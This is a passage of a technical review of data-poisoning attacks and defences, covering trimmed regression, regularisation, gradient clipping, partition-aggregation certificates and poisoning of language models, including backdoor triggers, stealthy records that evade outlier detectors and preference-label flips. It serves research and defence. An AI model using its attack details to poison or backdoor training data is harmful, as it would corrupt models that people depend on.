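The limit applies to the best possible fit, which TRIM may not find. In the experiments, the ratio of the error under attack to the clean error stayed below 1.46 at α = 12%, where the theorem's factor is 1.14, and reached 2.39 on one dataset at α = 20%. The result depended heavily on the records TRIM started with. Jagielski and colleagues suggest starting from a fit to all the data, which is reasonable when every value lies between 0 and 1. With uncapped features, starting there can fail completely. In the earlier example of 25 planted copies of x = 1,000 and y = −5,000, the fit to all the data already has a slope of −5, and TRIM keeps that slope.

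Even the best fit may predict some clean records very badly, because the theorem covers only (1 − α)n of them. Suppose 80 clean records belong to a common group with a response of 2, and 20 belong to a rare group, marked by its own feature, with responses scattered closely around 10. An attacker adds 20 records with the rare group's marker and a response of exactly −10. TRIM, used here without a penalty, has to drop 20 of the 120 records. It can fit the rest perfectly if it drops the 20 clean records in the rare group, but not if it drops the planted ones, because the clean responses are scattered. The best trimmed fit therefore predicts −10 for the rare group. The theorem still holds because this fit is perfect for 80 clean records, but its predictions are wrong by about 20 for each clean record in the rare group.

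Jagielski and colleagues argue that when α is small, the error on the remaining clean records should be close to the error on all the clean records. That would be true if TRIM dropped clean records at random, but the attacker influences which ones it drops.

### Planted records that look ordinary

The 2018 attacks were designed to do as much damage as possible to an undefended model. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker a second aim, keeping the planted records hard to detect, and varied the weight given to each aim. Their attacker knows the training data and the model, a ridge regression, but not which defence the victim uses. These attacks got past the leading regression defences, and in some cases a defended model predicted worse than an undefended one.

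Poisoned records placed closer to the clean data each do less damage, but an attacker can make up for this by planting more of them. Planting 1% of the records at a distance of 10 from the clean average moves the average by 0.1, and so does planting 10% of them at a distance of 1, where they may sit among the clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that planting many records is often realistic. Industrial sensors come from a few suppliers and share the same flaws, so someone who can compromise one device can compromise many more with little extra effort.

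Trimming can do harm when planted records fit the model well. If 20 planted records all fit better than at least 20 of the 100 clean ones, a rule that drops the 20 worst-fitting records drops only clean ones, and the contamination fraction rises from 16.7% to 20%.

Most of these defences also require an estimate of how many records are planted, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate can hurt the model whether or not anyone has attacked it. Their own defence, BayesClean, does not need this estimate. It fits a Bayesian regression, which estimates the uncertainty of every prediction, and rejects records according to where they fall within that uncertainty. It improved on the earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and many records were planted.

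Trimming can leave a model trained on clean data undistorted if the assumed number of poisoned examples is correct, whereas a fixed penalty always distorts it somewhat. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) tested both on a method that tunes a language model using pairs of answers, each labelled to show which answer is better. The attacker flips some of the labels. With no attack and the assumed number of flipped labels correctly set to zero, the trimmed versions produced exactly the same model as ordinary training, while versions with a small added penalty produced a slightly different one. Operators who can't rule out an attack would have to set the number above zero, and trimming would then discard or discount some good labels too.

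### Poisoned feature selection and the fixed penalty

Researchers already doubted before 2018 that penalties would protect a model under attack. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, studied classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. Such classifiers often use the lasso to choose a few informative features out of many. Xiao and colleagues made the lasso's choice of features almost random by planting fewer than 5% of the training files. Jagielski and colleagues reproduced the set-up with 300 training files, of which 5% is 15. An attacker could plausibly plant that many, since some malware detectors learn from files that the public submits. Ridge held up slightly better than the lasso, but the attack seriously damaged every method.

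*Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) called this picture "overly pessimistic". Xiao and colleagues had held the penalty strength λ constant however much poison they added, but a defender who chose λ again after the attack would pick a different value. In the 2021 paper, the defender chooses λ to minimise the loss on a small trusted validation set, while the attacker, who knows everything including the trusted records, chooses the planted records to maximise that same loss.

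Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published the larger version of the experiment in 2023. It used three image tasks: telling handwritten zeros from eights, trousers from pullovers, and aeroplanes from frogs. Each task had 5,000 training records. The first two also had 500 trusted records each, and the third had 1,000. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training records, or 35%, with wrongly labelled images, and optimised every pixel within its permitted range. The table describes the paper's curves of test error for logistic regression.

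| Penalty | Test error with no attack | Test error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises sharply |
| Chosen by cross-validation on clean data, then fixed | Low | Rises sharply |
| Very strong and fixed | Higher, especially for aeroplanes and frogs | Rises moderately |
| Chosen on the trusted set after the attack | About as low as with no penalty | Rises moderately, ending close to the very strong penalty |

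The second row resembles the test of Xiao and colleagues and gives a similarly bad result. The last row supports the reply to them. The chosen λ rose with the share of poison and then levelled off, so the defender accepted the drawbacks of a strong penalty only when the data were poisoned. Ridge and lasso penalties helped about equally.

The attack also changed which features mattered most. The 2023 paper measures this with Kuncheva's consistency index, which compares two selections of k features out of d that have r in common:

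(rd − k²)/(k(d − k)).

Identical selections score 1 on the index, and random ones score about 0. If two selections of 20 pixels out of 784 share ten pixels, the index is 0.49. In every task the index fell as poison increased. It generally fell less with a penalty than without one, but the selected features were less stable with a λ chosen for low error than with a very strong λ.

### What the result owes to the trusted records

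In the one-feature ridge example, with 100 clean records at x = 1 and y = 2, an attacker could push the λ chosen by ordinary cross-validation up or down. Suppose the defender instead chooses λ on trusted records with the same x and y values. The last column shows how that λ would affect a second, uncorrupted slope of 2, estimated from 100 similar records.

| Planted record | λ chosen | Attacked slope | Second slope |
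|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| x = 1, y = 1,000 | 499 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| x = 1,000, y = 50,000 | 24 million | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| x = 1,000, y = −5,000 | As large as allowed | Towards 0 | Towards 0 |

With the planted record at y = 50,000, cross-validation on the poisoned data set the penalty to zero and returned a slope of 50. Using the trusted records corrects this error completely but makes every other coefficient worse. With the last record, the most they can do is shrink the model to zero, because a penalty can shrink a slope but cannot reverse its sign. The image experiments capped pixel values, which kept out leverage points like these, so the good results there depend on the caps as well as on the trusted set.

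When λ was chosen on the trusted set, test error on digits and clothes was higher with a larger trusted set, and only the third task showed the opposite. The attacker in these experiments also uses the trusted set to optimise the planted records, and a larger set leads to poison that works better on new cases. An attacker who could not see the trusted records would not have this advantage.

A defender with 500 clean records could also train a model on those alone, and no planted record could affect it. The larger, poisoned dataset is worth using only if the penalised model performs better than the model trained on the clean records.

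### Neural networks

A neural network gives the attacker more ways to change the decision boundary than logistic regression does, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that penalties also made a bigger difference in networks. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an early version of their work, reports one of the few numerical error rates. With almost no penalty, the test error of a network with 266,433 coefficients, trained to tell dogs from fish, rose to 12% when 16.6% of the training records were poisoned. With a strong fixed penalty the error barely changed, and with the penalty strength λ chosen on trusted data it levelled off once poisoned records reached 10%. When each layer had its own λ, the values for the later layers grew faster, which suggests that the attack had most of its effect there.

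Larger image models rely on other kinds of regularisation, especially data augmentation. Two strong forms are mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. Borgnia and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, found that both made poisoning much less effective. Their tests included backdoors, in which planted images train the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a small trigger appears. CutMix greatly weakened the backdoor while improving accuracy on ordinary images. One likely reason is that it often covers the trigger or pastes it into an image with a different label, which weakens the link between trigger and label. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* had predicted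 that augmentation would help less against backdoors than against attacks on overall accuracy.

Gradient clipping works on the training steps rather than the images. At each step, the software computes the gradient for every record in a small batch, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, averages them all and adds random noise. Hong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, observed that the gradients of planted records tend to be longer than those of clean records and to point in different directions. Clipping and noise made models more resistant to most of the attacks they tried, even with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. One strong attack, which they considered unrealistic, still succeeded.

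In a batch of 100 with gradients clipped to length 1, a planted record contributes at most 0.01 to the average gradient. This limits its effect on one step, but training takes thousands of steps, and small pushes in the same direction add up. In a network, each push also changes the gradients at all later steps. Clipping alone therefore gives no useful limit on how much the record can change the final model, although it can be part of a certificate when combined with enough noise.

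An attacker crafts planted records by simulating the victim's training, and later attackers adapted by including the augmentation or clipping in that simulation. Records made this way can keep much of their effect under a defence that stops records made without simulating it. Attackers have adapted to filters too, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which planted records satisfied the conditions that outlier detectors check. The 2018 results also suggested that a stronger penalty can sometimes make those detectors less effective, so two defences together may give less protection than the sum of what each gives alone.

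### Datasets that resist without a defence

Some classifiers withstand the best known attacks without any defence. Suya and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, traced this to the data. They proved that, for normally distributed classes, a linear classifier can resist attacks on its overall accuracy if the classes are far apart, each class is tightly packed, and the planted records are confined to a small region.

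A support vector machine with one feature and no intercept shows why the distance and the region matter. Its score is βx, and its loss on a record with label y is max(0, 1 − yβx). Let m be the average of yx over the n clean records, which is large when both classes lie well on their own sides of zero. The attacker adds k records with yx = −u, the most harmful value that the pipeline accepts. When β is zero, raising it slightly changes the total loss at a rate of

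−nm + ku.

Because the total loss is convex, the best β is positive whenever this rate is negative, that is, whenever k/n is less than m/u. The classifier uses only the sign of the score, so the attack changes no predictions while k/n is below m/u. The table gives the number of planted records needed to reach this threshold.

| Average of yx in clean data (m) | Largest value accepted (u) | Planted records per 100 clean ones |
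|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.5 |

A ridge penalty does not change these thresholds, because λβ² has zero slope at β = 0. Tightening the cap from 40 to 4 raises them tenfold. The same formula explains why a single outlier ruined Zhao and colleagues' classifier. In their data, m was about 1 and the outlier was about 240 units out on the wrong side, so with 200 clean records the threshold was less than one record.

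If the model has an intercept, the attacker can also shift the boundary sideways. Tight packing matters here because a boundary that moves within an empty gap between the classes misclassifies no points.

A model can also look resistant because it was poor to begin with. Jagielski and colleagues found that their attacks did relatively little damage to the loan models, whose errors were already high because a straight line fits the loan data badly. For the lasso at a 20% poisoning rate, the best attack they compared gave an error of 0.0376 on loans, about a tenth of the figure for house prices.

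If a defence is tested only on data where the undefended model also withstands the attack, it will appear to work even if it has no effect. A fair test therefore needs a dataset on which the undefended model fails when attacked.

### Why a passed test is weaker than a bound

The damage from one attack is a lower limit on what the best attack could do, while a proved bound is an upper limit. Testing more attacks can raise the lower limit but cannot establish an upper one. For example, an engineer who tested the lasso on house prices with only the older attack would have reported an error of 0.054, although another attack with the same number of records could raise it to 0.369.

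Even a purpose-built attack usually does less harm than the worst case. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that finding the most harmful poisoned records is NP-hard in general, so they settle for records that small changes cannot make more harmful. A defence can therefore pass a test against these records because the search missed a stronger attack.

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) constructs a feature-selection problem in which the lasso is safe, with high probability, from an attacker who cannot see the data. Nearly every dataset from this problem has one unstable feature that a few planted records could make the lasso select. An attacker who can read the dataset finds that feature and succeeds, but a blind attacker has to guess which one it is. A test that used only blind attacks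 would therefore miss the lasso's weakness on this problem.

Readers therefore need to check which attacks a published claim of success covers. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested a new defence on 26 datasets and concluded that it "effectively mitigates the considered attacks". The number of datasets is good evidence that the result does not depend on a lucky choice of data, but not that the defence would work against attacks nobody had yet considered.

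Bounds have the opposite weakness, since they can be far above the damage any attacker could do. The most informative studies calculate both a bound and the damage from an actual attack. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* did this in 2017 for classifiers trained after outliers are removed, and its attack often came close to its approximate upper bound. A classifier that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens was hard to poison, but on film reviews, adding 3% poisoned records was enough to raise the test error from 12% to 23%.

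## Can a neural network carry a guarantee against poisoning?

The breakdown point is a poor measure of damage to a neural network, because enormous coefficients can be harmless. In a common type of network, multiplying the coefficients of one layer by 1,000 and dividing those of the next by 1,000 leaves every output unchanged. A backdoor, however, can ruin chosen outputs without making the coefficients unusually large. The proofs for trimming don't apply to neural networks either, because they describe the best possible fit, which training a network seldom finds.

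A certificate for a single prediction avoids these problems because it guarantees only that the network's answer to one input will stay the same after retraining with any k records changed. An older kind of guarantee limits the average loss instead, which works for simple classifiers but not for large networks.

### A limit on the average loss

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, the 2017 paper by Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, studies a pipeline that discards every record outside a permitted region and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The region might contain all records within a fixed distance of the average for their class. The attacker adds αn records to n clean ones, and only those inside the region have any effect. For any model θ, let

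U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean records + α × largest loss of θ on any permitted record.

Whatever the attacker adds, the total loss of any model θ, divided by n, is at most U(θ). The trained model has the smallest total loss, so its total divided by n is at most U(θ) for every θ. No record has a negative loss, so the trained model's average loss on the clean records is also at most U(θ). Suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 2 on every permitted record. If an attacker adds 3%, the trained model's average clean loss can't exceed 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11.

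To find a model with a small U, the algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted record that the current model fits worst and adjusts the model to fit it better. The records it finds also form an attack, so one calculation gives both an upper and a lower limit.

Applying this limit to new cases assumes that the loss on them is close to the loss on the clean training records, and that discarding the clean records outside the region does not change the model much. The calculation also needs a clean dataset, so it is better suited to testing during development than to checking data that may already be poisoned.

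Steinhardt, Koh and Liang tested the filter on two image tasks, distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. When the filter used the true class averages, none of the attacks they tried raised the test error above 4% on either task, even with 30% planted records. The proved limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. A real pipeline has to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data, which lets the attacker shift the region of data the filter accepts. When the filter used estimated averages, an attack with 30% planted records raised the error on the digits to 40%.

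Large networks violate the first assumption because they can fit nearly all their training records, both clean and planted. You can therefore tell little from a small loss on the clean training records about how a network will perform on new cases.

### Shards and votes

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to certify single predictions that works for any kind of model. It has three steps:

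1. Divide the training records into shards with a hash, a fixed rule that turns each record into a number. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by the number of shards and use the remainder as the shard number.
2. Train a separate network on each shard.
3. Give each new input to all the networks and return the class with the most votes, with a fixed rule for ties.

A record's shard must depend on that record alone. If the software assigned records to shards by their position in the file, one insertion near the top would move every later record to a different shard. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same records always produce the same network. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the records in each shard and fix the random seed.

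Inserting or deleting one record changes one shard, and so at most one vote. The worst that this vote can do is move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has A votes and the runner-up B, then after k insertions or deletions the winner still has at least A − k and the runner-up at most B + k. The answer can't change while

2k < A − B.

Suppose 201 networks vote 141 to 60. Inserting or deleting 40 training examples can flip at most 40 votes, so the vote is at worst 101 to 100 and the answer doesn't change. A 41st change could make it 100 to 101, so the certificate covers 40 insertions or deletions.

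Replacing a record can count as two changes, because the old version leaves one shard and the new version may land in another. The same vote therefore withstands 20 arbitrary replacements. The guarantee does not depend on keeping the hash secret. An attacker who knows the hash can aim each planted record at a different shard, but the calculation already counts every planted record as controlling a vote.

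The certificate also does not depend on what the planted records look like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it covers backdoors too, provided the trigger does not fool the model when it is trained on clean data.

### What the vote costs

Each network learns from only a small part of the data, so it is less accurate than one trained on all of it. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

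| Dataset | Training records | Shards | Accuracy of an average network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
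| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The 509 changes are 0.85% of the digit training set, while the nine changes are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. On CIFAR-10, the network with the guarantee is also much less accurate than ordinary networks trained on all 50,000 photographs, which classify well over 90% of the test images correctly.

Using more shards makes the networks less accurate, but the predictions on which they agree can withstand more changes. A certificate can cover at most half as many changes as there are shards, so with 50 shards the limit is 25 even if the vote is unanimous. At 20 changes, 50 shards certify 19% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 250 shards certify 34%.

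Training many networks is faster than it might seem, because each one is trained on few records. The 50 networks for CIFAR-10 took about 75 minutes in total to train on one graphics processor. After training, however, every prediction requires running every network.

A certified answer can also be wrong. The figures above count only correct answers, which researchers can identify because they have the true labels. A pipeline in use has only the votes, and a vote of 141 to 60 for the wrong class gets the same certificate as one for the right class. Rare classes are especially at risk. If a class has 100 records and there are 500 shards, about 82% of the shards contain no example of it. Networks trained on those shards can't vote for the class, so the system will give the wrong answer for it and may certify that answer against many changes.

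### Overlapping shards and run-off votes

The basic certificate assumes that every planted record takes a vote from the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces a method that weakens the attacker by making shards overlap. Finite Aggregation splits the data into many small parts and uses each part to train several networks. The total number of networks grows in proportion, so each record still affects the same share of them. But each planted record now affects a fixed group of networks, some of which didn't vote for the winner, so an attacker can no longer target the winner's supporters one at a time.

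Suppose 50 networks vote 30 to 15, with five votes for other classes, and each training record reaches only one network. Each change to the data can then narrow the gap by at most two votes, so the gap of 15 withstands seven changes. Now suppose there are 500 networks, each record reaches ten of them, and the vote is 300 to 150, with 50 votes for other classes. If every group of ten has the same mix of votes, a planted record can at worst give the runner-up six of the winner's votes and one vote from another class. That narrows the gap by 6 × 2 + 1 = 13, so the gap of 150 withstands 11 changes.

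Real groups are uneven and the attacker can choose the worst ones, so the gains are smaller in practice. The share of test images both classified correctly and certified rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB. These gains required 32 times as many networks. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much certificates for single predictions understate the whole system's resistance to poisoning. An attacker can sometimes change enough records to alter either of two answers, but not both. Neither answer can then be certified, even though at least one will stay the same. On CIFAR-10, with 50 separate shards and one changed record, they certified 67.85% of the images individually but guaranteed an overall accuracy of at least 68.79%.

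*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) keeps the shards but changes how the networks vote. In a plain vote, networks that choose neither of the two leading classes don't affect the gap between them. In a run-off, the first round selects the top two classes, and every network then votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Suppose 51 networks give 21 votes to "cat", 14 to "dog" and two to each of eight other classes. The gap of seven withstands three changes. If 12 of the remaining 16 networks score "cat" above "dog", the second round ends 33 to 18, and the gap of 15 withstands seven changes. The certificate must also rule out attacks that push "cat" out of the top two or replace "dog" with a stronger opponent, so the software calculates the fewest changes each kind of attack needs and takes the minimum.

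Run-offs added as much as 4.73 points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB without extra training. With 250 shards on CIFAR-10, training took about three hours, compared with 47.3 hours for a version of Finite Aggregation that used each record 16 times.

Rezaei and colleagues report a much larger gain for a version that trains 32 networks on each shard and averages their scores. At 20 changes, it certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation. The 47.6% figure comes from a single setting, and with 16 networks per shard it fell to 27.5%. Most of the gain came from better networks, because the run-off itself added at most 3.7 points to the averaged networks' results on CIFAR-10.

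### Adding noise to the training

Random noise can also limit the effect of a few poisoned records. Levine and Feizi describe a 2020 defence by Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues against attackers who can change only labels. In principle, it flips each training label at random with a fixed probability, trains a classifier, repeats this many times and takes the majority answer. Suppose there are two classes and the probability of a flip is 0.4. If an attacker changes one label, the chance that it is positive after the random flip goes from 0.6 to 0.4 or from 0.4 to 0.6, so the probability of any given answer changes by at most 0.2. An answer that 85% of the runs gave before the attack would still come from at least 65% of them, so it would remain the majority answer.

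Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the result without all the training runs. The noise reduced accuracy so much that the method classified fewer than 60% of clean MNIST images correctly. It also could not certify most images against even 200 changed labels.

Partitioning also does better than the smoothing method when the attacker can change only the labels. A pipeline can then learn general visual features from all the images without labels, and divide only the labels among the shards. With 1,000 shards, Levine and Feizi's version was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10 and certified half the test images against 392 changed labels, compared with 175 for the smoothing method. This guarantee would fail if the attacker could alter the images, because every network shares the features learned from them.

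Smoothing whole images is harder. On a set of 13,007 handwritten digits, one such method could certify against a distortion of at most two pixels in total across the entire training set. Methods that train on random subsets of the records give certificates that hold only with high probability. Wang and colleagues point out that the chance of a false certificate grows as a service answers more queries.

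Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the whole training process. Training is differentially private with privacy loss a if adding or deleting any one record changes the probability of every possible outcome by a factor of at most eᵃ. For k records, the factor is at most eᵏᵃ. The limit is meant to hide whether a particular person's record was in the data, but it also applies to planted records.

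If a model trained on clean data would approve a certain fraudulent loan with probability 0.001, and a is 0.1, ten planted records can raise that probability to at most 0.001 × e = 0.0027. With a = 1 the formula gives 22, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The definition can also certify the most likely answer. If the only two possible answers have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a is 0.1, then 16 changes can raise the second probability to at most 0.1 × e¹·⁶ = 0.495, so the first answer stays ahead, though it might not after 17 changes.

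Engineers usually train a differentially private network by clipping gradients and adding random noise, as in the gradient-shaping experiments. But a useful certificate against poisoning requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

### Following every update

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, which bounds the values each coefficient could reach during training under any permitted attack. At every step, the software calculates the range of possible updates and widens the coefficients' ranges accordingly. If every network within the final ranges gives the same answer to an input, that answer is certified. The pipeline needs only one network, so predictions take no more computation than usual.

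The ranges are hard to keep narrow because their width compounds from step to step. Suppose one planted record can directly move a coefficient by 0.002 at each step, which adds up to 0.2 over 100 steps. The gradients of the honest records also depend on the coefficients, so uncertainty about the coefficients creates uncertainty about the next update. If this widens the range by a further 5% per step, the range reaches 5.2 after 100 steps.

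Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* that such bounds can become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and that researchers had tested them only on small networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) combines certificates for poisoning, record deletion and differential privacy in one framework.

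### Exact certificates for changed labels

Partition certificates are calculated on the assumption that one bad record can change a shard's vote. For a shard with thousands of records, this is often far too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change in each shard to switch its vote to each of the other classes, and then find the combination of switched votes that changes the overall result with the fewest label changes.

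Suppose 11 networks vote 8 to 3. The standard certificate covers two changed labels, because three could switch three votes and make the result 5 to 6. If each of the eight networks switches only after 20 of its labels are changed, an attacker must change 60 labels to switch three votes, so the answer withstands 59.

Counting how many labels an attacker must change inside a shard to flip its prediction is hard for an ordinary network but feasible for an infinitely wide one. Such a network behaves like a much simpler model, whose prediction between two classes depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each training record. With strong enough regularisation, changing a label reverses the sign of that record's term and leaves the others alone. The attack that needs the fewest changes therefore starts with the labels whose terms most strongly support the current prediction, and the software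 only has to count how many changes flip it.

On CIFAR-10, ten shards withstood a median of 219 changed labels, while 1,000 shards of the same kind of model withstood 173. On MNIST, 12 shards withstood 356 and 1,200 withstood 82. Both comparisons used a strong ridge penalty. When the penalty was very weak, using more shards helped. A strong penalty makes each prediction depend on many records, so regularisation contributes to the guarantee here, as it did for ridge-penalised models with capped inputs.

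The figure of 219 shows that dividing the data more finely can waste resistance that a model already has. One undivided model kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the data, whereas a vote among 1,000 shards can never have a standard certificate above 500. The figure does not show that the new method protects CIFAR-10 better overall, since it is lower than the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported with different networks and a slightly different median.

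The proof is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The outputs of a real network of width w differ from those of an infinitely wide one by an amount of order ln(w)/√w with high probability, so a certificate could fail when a prediction is close to the decision boundary. The strong regularisation that simplifies the calculation can also reduce accuracy on clean data.

### Certificates for generated text

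A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If an attacker can change the third token, a certificate for the fourth no longer applies, because it was computed with the original third. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore has the networks vote on each token in turn. The certificate for a passage is the smallest of the certificates for its tokens.

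A guarantee against poisoning can certify stability or validity. Stability means that an attacker can't change any token. Validity means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output, though harmless wording may still change. Validity is usually much easier to certify. Suppose 500 networks vote on the next token, with 301 votes for one token, 150 for a second and 49 spread over others, and each poisoned record can change one network's vote. An attacker needs 76 records to change the result, by putting the second token ahead. Forcing a specific token that has no votes takes 151, because that token must overtake both leaders.

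Their largest test used an assistant that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on each shard.

| Version | Correct tool | Median certificate | Time per answer on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no extra training | 40% | None | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 models, all layers adjusted | 67% | 249 records | 150 seconds |
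| 500 models, last three layers adjusted | 54% | 163 records | About 25 seconds |

A median of 249 records is 0.5% of the training examples and nearly the maximum that 500 shards allow. Yet the assistant chose the wrong tool a third of the time. Running the models in parallel would bring the delay back to 0.3 seconds but would require far more hardware.

Longer text is harder to keep stable. Ghitu and Wicker also trained three language models on human preferences between pairs of answers, using 20 shards. With run-off voting, they could certify that an average of about eight tokens of an answer would stay the same if one record were poisoned, and about one token if nine were.

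The vote performed much better against an actual attack than its certificates guaranteed. When 10% of the preference data was poisoned, far more than the certificates cover, the success rate of an attack that made one model mention Tesla fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7% with the vote. This is a test result for only one kind of attack.

These certificates cover only the data used for the additional training. The models trained on each shard all start from the same pretrained model, so a record planted in the pretraining text could affect all 500 votes.

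### When the data are too sparse to divide

A graph network classifies items that are linked to one another, such as scientific papers connected by citations. An attacker can change the labels of some items or add and remove links. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that plain partitioning fails on common graph datasets because they have too few labels and links to divide among the shards. On Cora-ML, a citation dataset of papers in seven subject areas, a vote among 80 networks was about 40% accurate, compared with 78.8% for a single network trained on all the data. With 281 shards, each would have had only four labelled papers on average, fewer than the seven subjects.

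Dividing the links among shards causes a similar problem. With more than 50 shards, each one keeps almost no links, and the networks do little better than a classifier that ignores links. No attack on the links can affect that classifier, so a certificate for a graph network is useful only if the network's certified accuracy is higher than the classifier's accuracy.

Gosch and colleagues fill in the missing information separately within each shard. They first spread the known labels along links to neighbouring items, then train a network and add its most confident predictions as further labels. They also add links between items that the network predicts belong to the same class. The certificate remains valid because one planted label or link still affects only one shard, however many artificial labels or links the software derives from it. Accuracy typically rose to between 70% and 80%.

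This works because linked papers tend to share a subject. In networks where neighbours usually differ, the added labels and links would mislead. Predicting links also takes too much computation on large graphs.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Partitioning works best when a small shard is enough to learn the task. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed that this reflects a limit on every defence. Under their conjecture, if the most efficient learning method needs m clean records to predict a certain case accurately, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of n/m poisoned records in a dataset of n. If a task needs 1,000 clean records, a defence could tolerate at most on the order of 50 poisoned records in a dataset of 50,000.

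Suppose, for example, that images fall into 100 clearly separate groups and a learner only has to learn each group's name. It needs on the order of 100 labelled images before it is likely to have seen any given group. In a dataset of 10,000 there are about 100 images per group, so an attacker who swaps the names of two groups changes about 200 labels. No method could detect the swap, because the result looks exactly like clean data from a world where the two names are reversed. Doubling the number of groups would double the number of labelled images the learner needs and halve the number of labels the attacker has to change.

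Wang and colleagues proved the rule for this task and for one that requires pure memorisation, and derived similar limits for normally distributed classes. If the conjecture holds, partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, because a vote among n/m networks, each trained on m records, tolerates on the order of n/m changes. Improving it then requires methods that learn from less data. They tested this by using stronger data augmentation to help each network learn more from its few records. On CIFAR-10 the networks needed half as much data for the same accuracy, which allowed twice as many shards and roughly doubled the number of changes withstood. On traffic signs that number more than tripled.

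According to the conjecture, the number of poisoned records that the best available defence can tolerate grows with the dataset. The conjecture does not cover undefended training, where experiments found that about 250 planted documents were enough to poison language models across a wide range of dataset sizes.

Noisy labels are a problem for the conjecture itself. Suppose the correct label for some case appears on 50.5% of the relevant records and the wrong one on 49.5%. A learner needs about 16,400 records for a 90% chance that the majority is right, so in a dataset of a million, n/m is about 61. But the correct label leads by about 10,000 records, so an attacker has to change about 5,000 labels to overturn a simple majority of the whole dataset. As the two shares get closer to 50%, the number of changes needed grows without limit relative to n/m, provided the dataset is large enough, so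 the two can't match to within a constant factor. Partitioning is also far from the best defence in this case. A vote among 61 networks, each right with probability 0.9, would typically split 55 to 6 and withstand only 24 changes.

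## Does a larger training set dilute the poison?

Enough clean data makes a fixed number of planted records harmless when all records affect the same quantity and each record's influence is capped. If an attacker adds k votes to n honest ones, all between one and five stars, the average moves by at most 4k/(n + k) stars. For 250 planted votes, that limit is about 0.1 stars among 10,000 honest votes and 0.001 among a million. Ridge-penalised models with capped inputs behave the same way if the penalty strength stays fixed, because their coefficients can shift by at most an amount proportional to k/n.

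By this reasoning, language models should become harder to poison as their training sets grow. An attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to supply 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set. Experiments since 2025 have shown that far fewer documents can be enough to poison a model.

### The same 250 documents at every size

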